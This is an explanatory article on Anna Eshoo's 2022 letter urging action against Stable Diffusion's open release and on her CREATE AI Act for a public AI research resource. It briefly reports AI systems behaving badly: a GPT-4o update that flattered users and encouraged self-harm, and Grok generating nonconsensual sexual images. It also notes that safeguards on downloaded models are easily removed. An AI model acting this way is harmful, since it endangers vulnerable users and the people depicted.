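# Anna Eshoo on the open release of AI models, from the 2022 Stable Diffusion letter to the CREATE AI Act

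## Who is Anna Eshoo, and what was at issue when Stable Diffusion was released?

Anna Eshoo is an American Democrat who represented part of Silicon Valley in the U.S. House of Representatives from January 1993 to January 2025. Redistricting renumbered her district twice; in its later form it included Palo Alto, Mountain View, Sunnyvale and Redwood City. Two of her actions on artificial intelligence seem to conflict, though they concern access to different things for different people. In September 2022 she asked the White House to act against releases like that of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download. In July 2023 she introduced the CREATE AI Act, a bill to give researchers public computing power, data and models.

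Eshoo had worked on technology legislation for most of her career. She wrote two bills on electronic signatures that became law, and in 2009 she and Ed Markey introduced a bill for net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. She was also willing to challenge companies in her district. In 2022 she, Representative Jan Schakowsky and Senator Cory Booker introduced the Banning Surveillance Advertising Act, aimed at a kind of advertising that earns Google, a Mountain View company, much of its money.

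She also sat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and in 2024 the California Hospital Association listed her as ranking member (the senior Democrat) of the committee's health subcommittee. She had worked on biological threats for years before her 2022 letter about Stable Diffusion. She and Richard Burr created the original federal law on preparing for pandemics and biological attacks, and in March 2018 she and the Republican Susan Brooks launched the Congressional Biodefense Caucus.

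Her posts in AI policy carried less formal power. The Congressional AI Caucus is an informal group of House members who want policymakers to understand the technology and Americans to benefit from it. The caucus announced Eshoo as a vice chair under Jerry McNerney and Anthony Gonzalez, and the enlarged leadership's first project was to bring AI education, training and research to communities across the country. She later became a co-chair. In February 2024 the Speaker of the House included her in a new bipartisan task force on AI. By then she had announced that she would not run again.

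### The Task Force Act of 2020

On 4 June 2020, more than two years before the Stable Diffusion letter, Eshoo introduced the *National AI Research Resource Task Force Act of 2020* with Gonzalez, an Ohio Republican, and Mikie Sherrill, a New Jersey Democrat. Large models need expensive computers and large collections of data, which a few companies own but most universities lack. To address this, Eshoo proposed "pooling data, compute power, and educational resources" for researchers around the country, in a statement quoted in Inside Tech Media's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks to Create National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force* (2020).

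The bill set up a task force to study whether a national AI research resource was feasible and advisable and to draw up a plan for one, but it did not create the resource itself. The task force had 12 experts, four each from the federal government, universities and private organisations. Eshoo's text defined the resource as a system giving researchers and students computing power, housed together with datasets ready for AI work, plus educational tools and user support. The plan had to name an agency to run the resource and a structure to govern it, and to cover technical capabilities, obstacles to using government data, privacy and civil liberties requirements, and continued funding. The task force also had to assess security and recommend a framework for access controls.

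That last duty is relevant to what Eshoo did later, because her first proposal for wider access already assumed that someone would decide who got it. The definition also doesn't mention trained models. In 2020 she had in mind access to computers, data and teaching, so a supporter of the bill could have been for or against companies publishing finished models.

The law firm Mintz's *The National AI Research Resource and the CREATE AI Act* describes how Congress folded the bill into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, then folded that act into the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2021, the annual law that sets defence policy. President Trump vetoed the defence act in December 2020, but Congress overrode him. Inside Global Tech's *AI Update Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2021) noted that the Senate completed the override in a rare New Year's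 Day vote.

Congress kept most of Eshoo's text. The version in the U.S. Code (2020) still has a task force of 12 members and nearly the same list of questions, but it allows 12 months for an interim report and six more for a final one, instead of the six and three months she had proposed. Congress also added civil rights to the privacy assessment, and civil and disability rights organisations to the groups the task force had to consult.

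Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* (2021) credits Stanford HAI, the university's centre for AI research and policy, with a leading role in shaping the provision. Stanford adjoins Palo Alto, and academic researchers were among those who stood to gain most, so Eshoo was helping neighbours as well as acting on principle. The task force started in June 2021, and the White House's *The Biden Administration Launches the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force* (2021) promised a roadmap to "democratize access to research tools". The task force's work later became the basis for the CREATE AI Act.

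### Two image generators

Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, used the same word a year later in its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, saying its model would run on ordinary hardware, "democratizing image generation". The company meant something much broader than a research facility with a list of approved users.

Stable Diffusion turns a written description into a picture. As Rosenberg (2022) explained in the Axios article *AI-generated images open cans of worms*, such programs start from a random pattern of dots and change it step by step until it fits the request. What the model learns is stored in its weights, which are numbers that set how strongly its small processing units act on one another. During training, a computer adjusts these numbers until the model's output matches the examples. The weights are saved in a file, in this case a few gigabytes, and anyone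 with the file and a suitable computer can run the model without the developer's involvement.

Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led the work on Stable Diffusion, building on their own earlier research. Stability AI supplied a cluster of 4,000 A100 chips, which ran for about a month. University research therefore depended on a company's computers, a kind of dependence that Eshoo's task force was meant to reduce in the United States.

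Stability AI planned to release the model in stages. It let testers use the model on its own servers, then offered the weights to researchers who had obtained access. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) records that the weights leaked 12 days after the first hosted release. On 22 August 2022, Stability AI published them for everyone. A week later, the developer Willison (2022) wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that one crucial difference from OpenAI's DALL-E was that Stability AI had "released the whole thing."

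DALL-E 2 did much the same job as Stable Diffusion, but it ran on OpenAI's computers. Users sent OpenAI a description and got pictures back. In August 2022 new users had to join a waiting list, from which OpenAI was inviting a million people. Under the terms in OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), each user got 50 free credits in the first month and 15 in every later month. One credit bought four pictures, and a further 115 credits cost $15, or about three cents a picture.

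OpenAI could intervene at several points. It had removed the most explicit material from the training data. Its filters checked descriptions and uploaded images, and its policy barred violent, adult and political content. The company rejected both uploads with realistic faces and attempts to produce the likeness of public figures. Automated systems and human staff watched for misuse. OpenAI kept a waiting list until September, after Stable Diffusion's release. By then, more than 1.5 million people were making over two million images a day, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022).

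People could use Stable Diffusion without an invitation. They could use DreamStudio, Stability AI's own service, where the company ran the model much as OpenAI ran DALL-E 2, or they could download the weights and code and run the model on their own computers. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* listed a requirement of 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, which consumer cards could supply. Users who ran the model themselves paid no fee per image and didn't have to let anyone else see their descriptions or the results. Programmers could also alter the model or build it into a product.

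The download came with some restraints. Its licence allowed commercial use, made users responsible for using the model ethically and legally, and had to accompany every copy. The download also included a safety classifier, a separate program that checks the model's pictures and removes some of them. The classifier was on by default, but Stability AI said it was meant to remove what the user might not want, and invited the community to help improve its adjustable settings. Emad Mostaque, the chief executive, told TechCrunch that apart from illegal content there was minimal filtering and "it is on the user to use it as they will". Rosenberg quoted this remark as an example of an "anything goes" approach.

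The important difference between the two companies' filters was where they ran. OpenAI's ran on its own server, so users could send requests and receive answers but could not reach the filter. Stability AI's classifier was downloaded to the user's computer, and the user could run the model without it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls external safeguards trivial to disable for anyone who has the model.

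Safeguards trained into the weights are harder to remove, and keeping dangerous material out of the training data can make them harder still to remove. Yet Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can make tampering harder but can't prevent it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that many users lack the skill or motive to tamper with a model, and says the danger comes from the few who have both.

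Filters on a server can also fail when people find wordings that get past them, and Casper and colleagues count hosted models as vulnerable to such tricks. But the operator can fix a filter for every user at once. OpenAI did so that summer, and in September it reported that its filters were better at rejecting sexual and violent requests. Stability AI could improve DreamStudio in the same way. It could also publish a better classifier for downloaded copies of the model, but it could not make anyone install it.

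### Open release and structured access

Open release means publishing a trained model so that anyone can download, run and alter it. In her letter, Eshoo calls this "open-source", a term from ordinary software. It fits models only loosely, because a developer can publish the weights but withhold the training data. Solaiman distinguishes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. At its launch, DALL-E 2 was in the middle, as a hosted system.

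*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave the controlled alternative its usual name. The paper describes a file of weights as both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. Under structured access, the developer lets people use the tool in limited ways but keeps the information. Shevlane's early example was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that approved customers used through an interface from 2020.

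Shevlane argues that developers of a dual-use technology, one with both beneficial and harmful applications, cannot publish a part of a model that is enough for good uses but too little for bad ones. Researchers at Microsoft had tried something similar with DialoGPT, a chatbot prone to offensive replies. They published the model but withheld the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either got no text or found substitute code online, which gave them the complete system. Developers also cannot limit a model to selected recipients for long, because any recipient can pass the file on, as happened with the early leak of Stable Diffusion.

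The main objections to open release follow from this. A developer cannot recall weights once it has published them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published. The developer also cannot see what people do with their copies, so it cannot bar users who break the rules or learn much about how common misuse is.

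The opposing worry is that a handful of companies will own the technology and set the terms for everyone else. Solaiman, who worked at Hugging Face, the platform that distributed Stable Diffusion's weights, treats this as one of the most prominent arguments for giving access. Stability AI (2023) told a Senate subcommittee that small firms can build competing products on an open model without training their own, and that researchers can "look under the hood" for faults that a closed developer might never disclose. Stability AI had a business to defend, but its point about research has other support. Casper and colleagues, who are much concerned with the dangers, credit the open release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier.

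Much of the disagreement is about whether outsiders need the weights to get these benefits. Shevlane thinks that often they do not. A developer could let academics test a private model without giving them the weights, and governments or other bodies could decide who gets access instead of the company. Little of this existed for image generators in 2022. A researcher with a DALL-E 2 account could type descriptions and study the pictures, and Solaiman judges that this kind of hosted access limits outside research. A bank or hospital may also want to train a model on confidential records without sending them to a supplier, which is hard to do without the weights. Stability AI emphasized this use to the Senate.

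Published weights are of little use to someone without the computers to run them. This still limits who can use the largest open models, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) expects their misuse to be concentrated among well-resourced actors for that reason. University laboratories also lack the computers to work with these models, and a public computing resource of the kind Eshoo proposed in 2020 would help them. Hardware kept almost no one from running Stable Diffusion, however, and its developer could not control who used it once it was released.

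## What did the September 2022 letter ask for, and how has its argument held up?

Eshoo wrote to the White House on 20 September 2022, four weeks after Stability AI published Stable Diffusion's weights, and announced the letter two days later. She addressed it to Jake Sullivan, President Biden's National Security Advisor, and Alondra Nelson, who was running the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Her press release uses "NSA" for Sullivan's title, not for the National Security Agency. Vote Smart, a group that archives politicians' statements, reproduces the text.

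Eshoo urged the officials to act against Stable Diffusion and similar releases with any powers they had, including export controls, the federal rules that require a licence to send listed goods, software or technical data abroad. She also asked them to brief her office on any further powers the executive branch might need. She seems to have been unsure that existing law was enough, because later in the letter she asks them only to "investigate the possibility" of using export controls on models.

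Eshoo targeted "unsafe" models in the letter and did not ask for an end to open release. But she never defined "unsafe", so an official reading the letter could not have worked out which models needed a licence.

### The case against Stability AI

Eshoo cited reports that people had used Stable Diffusion to make pictures of violently beaten Asian women, which then appeared in online chat rooms. Users of the message board 4chan had devoted several threads to pornography made with the model, some of it showing real people. She also listed propaganda, disinformation and possible copyright violations among the things that Stable Diffusion could produce and DALL-E 2 blocked. She gave examples but did not say how many cases there were, and she acknowledged that nobody could know the full extent of the misuse because people were running the model on their own computers.

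Eshoo charged that Stability AI "knew or should have known" what would happen. The phrase comes from negligence law, which holds people responsible for harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen. Her best evidence was a message from Emad Mostaque, the chief executive, to users on the chat service Discord. He wrote that anyone who wanted to make offensive or sexual images should do it on their own graphics processors once the model was out, and he named processors that would work. Mostaque clearly expected people to make such images. But Eshoo's treatment of the message as instructions for misuse is a harsh reading, because most sexual and offensive images of adults are legal, and the message can also be read as a rule about what the company would not allow on its own service.

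She also overstated when she wrote that the company had taken no discernible steps to prevent misuse. Later in the letter she mentions the licence terms and the tool that blocks some images, and says users could easily bypass the tool. It would have been fairer to say that the precautions were weak, and Stability AI's later conduct supports that criticism. In its May 2023 submission to the Senate, Stability AI said that it removed potentially unsafe images from the training data of the versions it developed alone. It could have pressed for the same precaution before the first release. By then the company was also distancing itself somewhat from that release. Stability AI's *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) attributes version 1.0 to the university team in Munich and version 1.5 to Runway, although Stability AI had announced the August 2022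 release as its own.

Eshoo suspected that Stability AI had rushed the release for financial reasons, citing reports that it was in talks to raise capital and had released the model soon after training it. Yet she commended the company's aim of democratizing access to AI, by which she meant giving people outside the largest companies the means to build and test it. She pointed to her own work on a national research cloud and thought that wider access might weaken the incentive to release unsafe models, though she did not explain how.

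Eshoo compared AI models with nuclear information and materials, which she wrote can produce energy or "horrible atrocities", and pointed out that the government already controls dual-use technical data. She did not claim that an image generator is as dangerous as a bomb. The comparison is still a poor guide to policy. Enriched uranium is scarce and hard to make, and inspectors can measure it, whereas anyone can copy a file of weights for almost nothing. Nuclear weapon designs are a closer match, but governments protect those by keeping them secret, and Stable Diffusion had already been public for a month when she wrote.

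### The replies from industry

Ryan Khurana answered Eshoo on 10 October in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022). He was chief of staff at WOMBO.ai, a generative AI company that could gain from cheap open models.

Khurana argued that the law should punish people who misuse a tool and not restrict the tool itself, unless its maker intended the harm. Nobody restricts Photoshop in advance just because some people make vile pictures with it. This approach works when the police can find the offender. In May 2024 the Justice Department announced charges against a Wisconsin man accused of using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of sexual images of minors. Investigators learned of him because Instagram reported his account for sending such images. If he had kept them on his own computer, there might have been no report, which is the situation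 that worried Eshoo.

Khurana also appealed to the First Amendment, which protects a lot of offensive and pornographic speech. He was right about much of Eshoo's list, including most violent images, adult pornography and propaganda. The objection is weaker for images of children. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on virtual child pornography made without real children, but it did not extend that protection to pictures of real people under 18, which Eshoo was writing about. A licence for model weights would raise a different question, because the government would be restricting a file of numbers rather than a picture. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but would still build free-speech protections into any licensing scheme.

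Khurana's most persuasive objection was about the concentration of power, because Eshoo herself had been trying since 2020 to loosen the largest companies' hold on AI. But he went too far when he wrote that the era in which whoever has the most computing power wins was ending. In its 2024 comments, Stability AI put the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 at $100 million. Small firms can avoid that expense by using an open model, but only if someone with a great deal of money trains one and gives it away.

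Stability AI also argued that responsibility for an open model is shared, because other parties adapt it, host it and build products on it after release. The company's 2024 comments add that the original developer may be able to see or control little of what those parties do. Stability AI gave this as a reason to divide responsibility, whereas Eshoo had given it as a reason not to release the model.

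Eshoo and Stability AI agreed on more than the letter suggests. In 2023 Stability AI asked for public investment in computing similar to what Eshoo's task force had recommended, and accepted that extremely powerful models might need extra safeguards. Unlike Stability AI, Eshoo counted an image generator among those models, because she was judging it by the harm that individuals could do with it.

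### The forecast about images of children

Eshoo thought it "both plausible and probable" that people had already used Stable Diffusion to make pornographic images of real minors, but she had no direct evidence. The training data also turned out to have a problem she had not mentioned.

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, published a study of LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion links to web images with their captions. Stable Diffusion's developers had trained the model on parts of it. Thiel used the dataset's own safety scores to pick out suspicious entries, then had them checked against digital fingerprints of known abuse images, with help from the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. He identified 3,226 suspected entries, and outside bodies confirmed 1,008 of them. That is a tiny share of the dataset,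 but the true number was probably higher, because many links were dead and fingerprints match only images that investigators already know.

The study supports both sides of the argument over openness. Thiel could conduct it because the dataset was public, and outsiders could not have checked OpenAI's training data in the same way. But open release also made the problem hard to fix. According to Axios (2024), David Evan Harris, a policy adviser at the University of California, Berkeley, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that companies such as Hugging Face had still not taken down versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

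Thiel's study concerned the model's training data. The best regular counts of abuse images made with image generators come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation whose analysts assess material found online against the UK's legal definition of child sexual abuse imagery. They identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, according to bdnews24's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* gives a figure of 4,512 for all of 2025.

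The longer trend is less smooth than that comparison implies. *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), counts 8,029 images and videos for 2025, 14% more than the year before, which puts the 2024 total at about 7,000. Only 13 of the 2024 items were videos, compared with 3,440 in 2025, according to the IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’*. If the IWF counted the same way throughout, still images fell by about a third in 2025, while videos rose sharply, and still images rose again in 2026.

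These are counts of what analysts found, so they depend on where the analysts looked and leave out anything people kept private. The published totals also don't separate images made with open models from those made on a company's service, so the share that comes from open release is unknown. Eshoo was right about the kind of harm to expect, and the Wisconsin charges concern the model she named.

In early January 2026, a hosted system, xAI's chatbot Grok, produced the same kind of material in public when users of the social network X asked it for sexual images of people who had not consented. In *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan*, a statement to a House hearing, the Democrat Zoe Lofgren (2026) said there were thousands of these images, including child pornography. xAI ran the model on its own computers and could have refused every request.

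Eshoo's contrast between Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 therefore depended partly on OpenAI's choices. A company that hosts its own model can block abuse, but only if it chooses to. xAI did tighten Grok's image tools for all users that same month.

Britain has tried a narrower remedy than Eshoo proposed. It is now illegal there to adapt or distribute AI models designed to generate child abuse material, bdnews24 notes. The ban fits Khurana's exception for tools made for a harmful purpose, and does not cover general-purpose models such as Stable Diffusion. The IWF thinks this is too little and wants a law requiring companies to build systems that cannot produce such images.

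### Whether export controls could have worked

An export licence is useful before a developer publishes a model, but by the time Eshoo wrote, people around the world had copies of Stable Diffusion, and no American rule could retrieve them. The law was also an obstacle, because the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces, exempt software already in wide circulation, as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains.

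It was also harder for American officials to act because Stability AI was a London company and the university team was in Munich. They would have had to work mainly through Runway, a New York company, or the American website that hosted the files. They might have had more influence over later versions.

Export controls are also hard to apply to misuse inside the United States, since an American who downloads a file at home exports nothing. However, the regulations also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export. A publisher cannot tell which visitors to a public download page are citizens, so under a strict rule it would have to identify everyone who wanted the file or not publish it.

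An article in Just Security, an online journal of national security law, argues that such controls would destroy open access but do little about domestic misuse. These objections are in tension, because a rule that ended public downloads would also keep the model from many Americans who meant harm. However, the rule would keep the model from everyone else too, and an approved American recipient could still pass it to another American.

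An export rule can restrict access to AI models within the United States, as happened in June 2026, though that case involved hosted models. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that the company needed a licence to give any foreign national access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all its customers, including Americans, according to Khawam (2026) in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The order ended on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

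Lawyers disagreed about whether Commerce had this power. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal authority plausible. The Harvard Law Review essay was more sceptical, because someone who types a question and gets an answer never receives the weights, so it is a stretch to say the company has released its technology. Handing over the weights probably would count as a release. Export law thus suits Eshoo's target, a file of weights, better than it suits a hosted service. But Commerce could suspend access to Anthropic's models and restore it 18 days later only because Anthropic had kept the weights to itself.

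### Federal policy after the letter

Neither Sullivan nor Nelson appears to have answered Eshoo in public. She wrote to both offices again in October 2022, about biosecurity. The White House's next major step, in July 2023, was a set of voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, complained in a 2023 letter that the companies did not seem inclined to extend those commitments to the models they released openly.

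In July 2024, Eshoo got something like the study she had wanted. President Biden had ordered the Commerce Department to examine models with widely available weights, and the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration wrote the report. The agency concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights at that time. It recommended that the government collect evidence, watch for particular risks and prepare to act if they grew.

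Biden's order targeted much larger models than the one that had alarmed Eshoo. It defined the models of concern as having at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, while Stability AI's image models had between 800 million and 8 billion.

The government came closest to her export-control idea in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration and just after she had left Congress. A new Commerce rule required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. As *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out, it excluded models whose weights were public, because a licence can only protect weights that are still secret. Eshoo had wanted controls because a developer had published its model, but under this rule publishing a model exempted it. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, saying it would have stifled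 American innovation.

The same administration has mostly favoured open models made in the United States. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) notes that Washington sees geostrategic value in advanced open models. In August 2026 the White House gave AI companies a framework for voluntary government testing of frontier models before release, and exempted open ones, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

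Chinese models have met with more suspicion. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, expected the administration to add some Chinese companies to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the firms it names. According to Tech Policy Press, officials also suggested export controls and other limits on Chinese open models, in retaliation for allegedly copying capabilities from closed American ones. These plans were meant to protect American companies from competitors. The Tech Policy Press article opposes a ban on open models but supports requiring developers to reduce foreseeable risks, whether or not they publish the weights. Eshoo wanted something similar from Stability AI.

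In late 2026, an American company could therefore still publish a model's weights without a general requirement to obtain an export licence. The August exemption may not be permanent. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua, says that open models might have to be reviewed later if their capabilities increase sharply.

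## What would the CREATE AI Act open up, and to whom?

Ten months after her letter on Stable Diffusion, Eshoo introduced the CREATE AI Act, a bill to give researchers at approved American institutions access to public computing power, data and AI models. The bill did not limit what private companies could release, including models like Stable Diffusion.

Eshoo introduced the bill, H.R. 5077, on 28 July 2023 with the Republicans Michael McCaul and Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Don Beyer. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, had introduced the Senate version, S. 2714, a day earlier. CREATE AI stands for "Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence", but many Americans would not have been eligible to use those resources.

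### Why Eshoo wanted a public resource

In the findings of the U.S. House of Representatives' *CREATE AI Act of 2023*, Eshoo wrote that often only very large technology companies had the computers and data needed for advanced AI research. She blamed this for a lack of diversity among AI researchers.

Eshoo relied on the task force that Congress had created from her 2020 bill. Four months before her letter, the NAIRR Task Force (2022) had proposed in an interim report to "strengthen and democratize" American AI research. It published its final report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem*, in January 2023. The task force found that rich universities and national laboratories also had good access to computing power, so Eshoo simplified a little when she named only companies. It also noted that private investment in AI had more than doubled between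 2020 and 2021, to about $93.5 billion, while the number of new companies had fallen.

The task force estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion would buy computing power, data and other resources, with $750 million spent every two years to keep the equipment up to date. The organisation running the service would need $55 million to $65 million a year, and outside evaluators another $5 million.

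That is a lot of money for university research, but the largest developers spend on a similar scale. *CREATE AI Act of 2023*, from the American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute, cites estimates of $5 million to $200 million for training one frontier model. At the top of that range, a $750 million round, shared by researchers across the country, would pay to train fewer than four models. Researchers could train smaller models and study large ones, but they would still depend on companies for the most capable models.

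Eshoo adopted most of the task force's plan for running the resource. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, would have a year after enactment to set it up. An office inside NSF would oversee daily work and choose a non-governmental operator by competition. Eshoo required at least three full-time staff in that office, while the task force had wanted eight to ten. A steering subcommittee of federal agencies, under the director of OSTP, would approve the operating plan and request the budget.

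### What researchers would get

The resource had to offer several services, to the extent that Congress funded them. Researchers would use a mix of institutions' own computers and commercial cloud services, so some of the public money would go to large technology companies. Researchers would also have an open-source software environment, whose programs people may read and change. This does not imply that the AI models are open.

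The bill would also provide curated datasets, teaching materials, technical help and testbeds for measuring how well AI systems work. Officials would explore ways to give researchers federal statistical data.

The bill would give researchers two ways to use models. One would be a programming interface offering "structured access", with the provider keeping the weights. The other would be an "open data commons" where researchers could share data, code and models with each other, which could include the weights. Eshoo's 2020 definition of the resource did not mention trained models.

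### Who could use it

Applicants had to be based in the United States and affiliated with an eligible American organisation. Universities, non-profits, federal agencies and federally funded research centres qualified. A small business qualified only if it had received federal funding. The directors of NSF and OSTP could add other kinds of organisation.

| Applicant | Eligible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
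| Student at an American university | Yes | Universities are eligible organisations |
| Start-up without federal funding | No | A small business needs a federal award first |
| Hobbyist with no affiliation | No | Individuals cannot apply on their own |
| Employee of a listed foreign state | No | An American affiliation does not lift the ban |

The listed states are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The ban also covered anyone authorised to act for one of them, but it did not depend on nationality. A Chinese citizen studying at an American university could apply unless they worked or acted for the Chinese government. The 2026 order on Anthropic's models, by contrast, covered every foreign national.

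The rule on start-ups could have disappointed some of the bill's supporters. NewMexico.AI, a small company, said in a July 2023 announcement from Senator Cory Booker's office that it could not afford the processors to train new models, and that the resource "would put that power in our hands". Under Eshoo's text, the company would first have needed either a federal award or a decision by the two directors to admit firms like it.

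Eligible applicants would still need approval for their projects. The operator would review applications for privacy, ethics, civil rights, safety and security, and audit research done on the resource. It would have to give "a significant percentage" of the computing power to projects mainly about these subjects, and prioritize them when demand exceeded supply. Eshoo did not set the percentage and let other topics in the public interest count, so the operator would have a lot of discretion.

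Nextgov/FCW's *AI Research Task Force Votes to Send Final Report to Congress, President* (2023) describes two routes to computing time that the task force had suggested. A federal agency could include a share of the resource in a research award, or researchers could apply for time through peer review, with separate tracks for small first projects and large ones. Everyone would get a free tier, and the operator could charge for use beyond it.

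The bill required minimum security standards for all users and allowed stricter tiers where the risk was higher. The task force had proposed an open zone for ordinary science and a secure one for legally protected data. These tiers would mainly protect the data and computers, and would do little to limit how people used a finished model elsewhere.

### If a university team wanted to publish its model

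Suppose a university team wanted to use the resource to train an image generator and then publish the weights. The team would be eligible, but its application would have to pass the safety review and would rank behind safety projects if computing power was short. The reviewers would see only a plan, before anyone knew what the finished model could do.

The bill neither requires nor forbids the team to publish. It does not define an unsafe model or set out what should happen if an audit finds one. Eshoo evidently expected researchers to share some models, since the bill provides for a commons, but she did not specify whether people outside the approved institutions could download them.

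The operator could have filled some of these gaps. It had to set safety requirements for AI systems developed with the resource, and these could have included a check before release. But it could also have left the decision to release to the team. If a team broke the rules, the operator could presumably have refused it more computing time, but it could not have recalled weights the team had already released.

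Eshoo's own bill could therefore have paid for an American model like Stable Diffusion, with the government, rather than Stability AI, supplying the computing power. The main difference is that someone would have asked about safety before training began.

### Would public access have discouraged unsafe releases?

Eshoo suggested in her letter that wider access might weaken the incentive to release unsafe models, and the bill gives some idea of how. Researchers who can test a model through an interface have less need for its weights, which weakens a company's case for publishing them in the name of research.

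But this would probably have made little difference to Stability AI. Eshoo suspected that the company had rushed the release to raise capital, and public computers for academics would not have removed that motive. The hobbyists and independent programmers who used Stable Diffusion would still have wanted a model they could run themselves, because the bill left most of them out. Public computing could even have led to more releases, since more university teams could have afforded to train models.

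A pilot version of the resource has run since January 2024, and companies have continued to publish model weights. These companies include OpenAI, which had kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers. The pilot is too small to settle the question, but so far little evidence supports Eshoo's suggestion. The bill would more plausibly have improved safety through the research it favoured, which might produce better tests and safeguards for both open and closed models.

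### Supporters and critics

Microsoft and Anthropic supported the bill in 2023. Both had commercial reasons to do so, since Microsoft sells cloud computing and Anthropic sells access to its models through an interface. Several former members of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which had recommended a resource like the one in the bill, also supported it.

The American Action Forum liked the idea of keeping talented researchers in universities but thought too many bodies would share authority. The steering subcommittee, the NSF office, the operator and advisory committees could all slow a purchase or a decision about who got computing time. It also worried that money from several agencies' budgets would be unreliable, and that researchers might prefer a private employer with steadier funding.

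Its third concern was that diversity requirements could conflict with the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on affirmative action and distract from research. This criticism applied more to the task force, which wanted diversity built into every part of the resource, than to Eshoo's bill. The bill provided for outreach and better access for groups underrepresented in science, but did not reserve computing time for them.

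Obernolte and Beyer answered the objection about cost when they reintroduced the bill in March 2025, after Eshoo had left Congress. CRA's *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* reports that they added a section on donations from companies and federal agencies, and said this would avoid "a massive new federal expenditure". Eshoo's text had already allowed in-kind contributions, so the change was partly a matter of emphasis.

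The Computing Research Association (CRA) represents many of the researchers who would benefit, but it was uneasy about the new version. Like the bill Eshoo introduced, it authorised no specific sum. If Congress provided no money, NSF would have to divert funds from other research, and CRA doubted that donations could make up the difference. Donations also leave the resource dependent on large companies, whose dominance was Eshoo's reason for proposing the resource. A company that donates access to a model can keep the weights and set the terms of use.

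### The bill in Congress

The Senate Commerce Committee approved its version of Eshoo's bill on 31 July 2024, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP) bill tracker *CREATE AI Act of 2023*. The House Science Committee followed on 11 September, and AIP's *CREATE AI Act* lists 56 Democrats and 12 Republicans as cosponsors of the House bill. But Congress did not enact the bill before the session ended in January 2025. Lofgren (2026), in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup*, credited Eshoo as its original sponsor and said it had been "ready for the finish line".

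The House Science Committee took up the new version, H.R. 2385, on 25 June 2026. Obernolte argued that as computing costs rose, advanced research might happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee approved the bill 29–0.

Before that vote, the members replaced the whole text with a shorter one from Obernolte. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026) differs greatly from Eshoo's bill, though the committee described it as making "conforming and technical changes". NSF would have to establish the resource only if its director judged the pilot successful, and the text gives no test of success and no deadline. The substitute also drops the language on underrepresented groups and the steering subcommittee. Removing the subcommittee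 partly meets the complaint about divided authority.

This version also drops most of the safety checks in Eshoo's bill. The operator would no longer have to review applications for safety, audit the research or favour safety projects. NSF would still review the resources for safety and ethical concerns, and the operator would train new users in safety and ethics.

The list of eligible organisations is almost the same, so the student would still qualify, but the unfunded start-up and the hobbyist would not. Obernolte replaced the ban on employees of listed states with a rule that an eligible organisation may not operate in a "foreign country of concern". Read literally, this could exclude a whole American university because it has a campus in China. General federal rules on research security would still apply.

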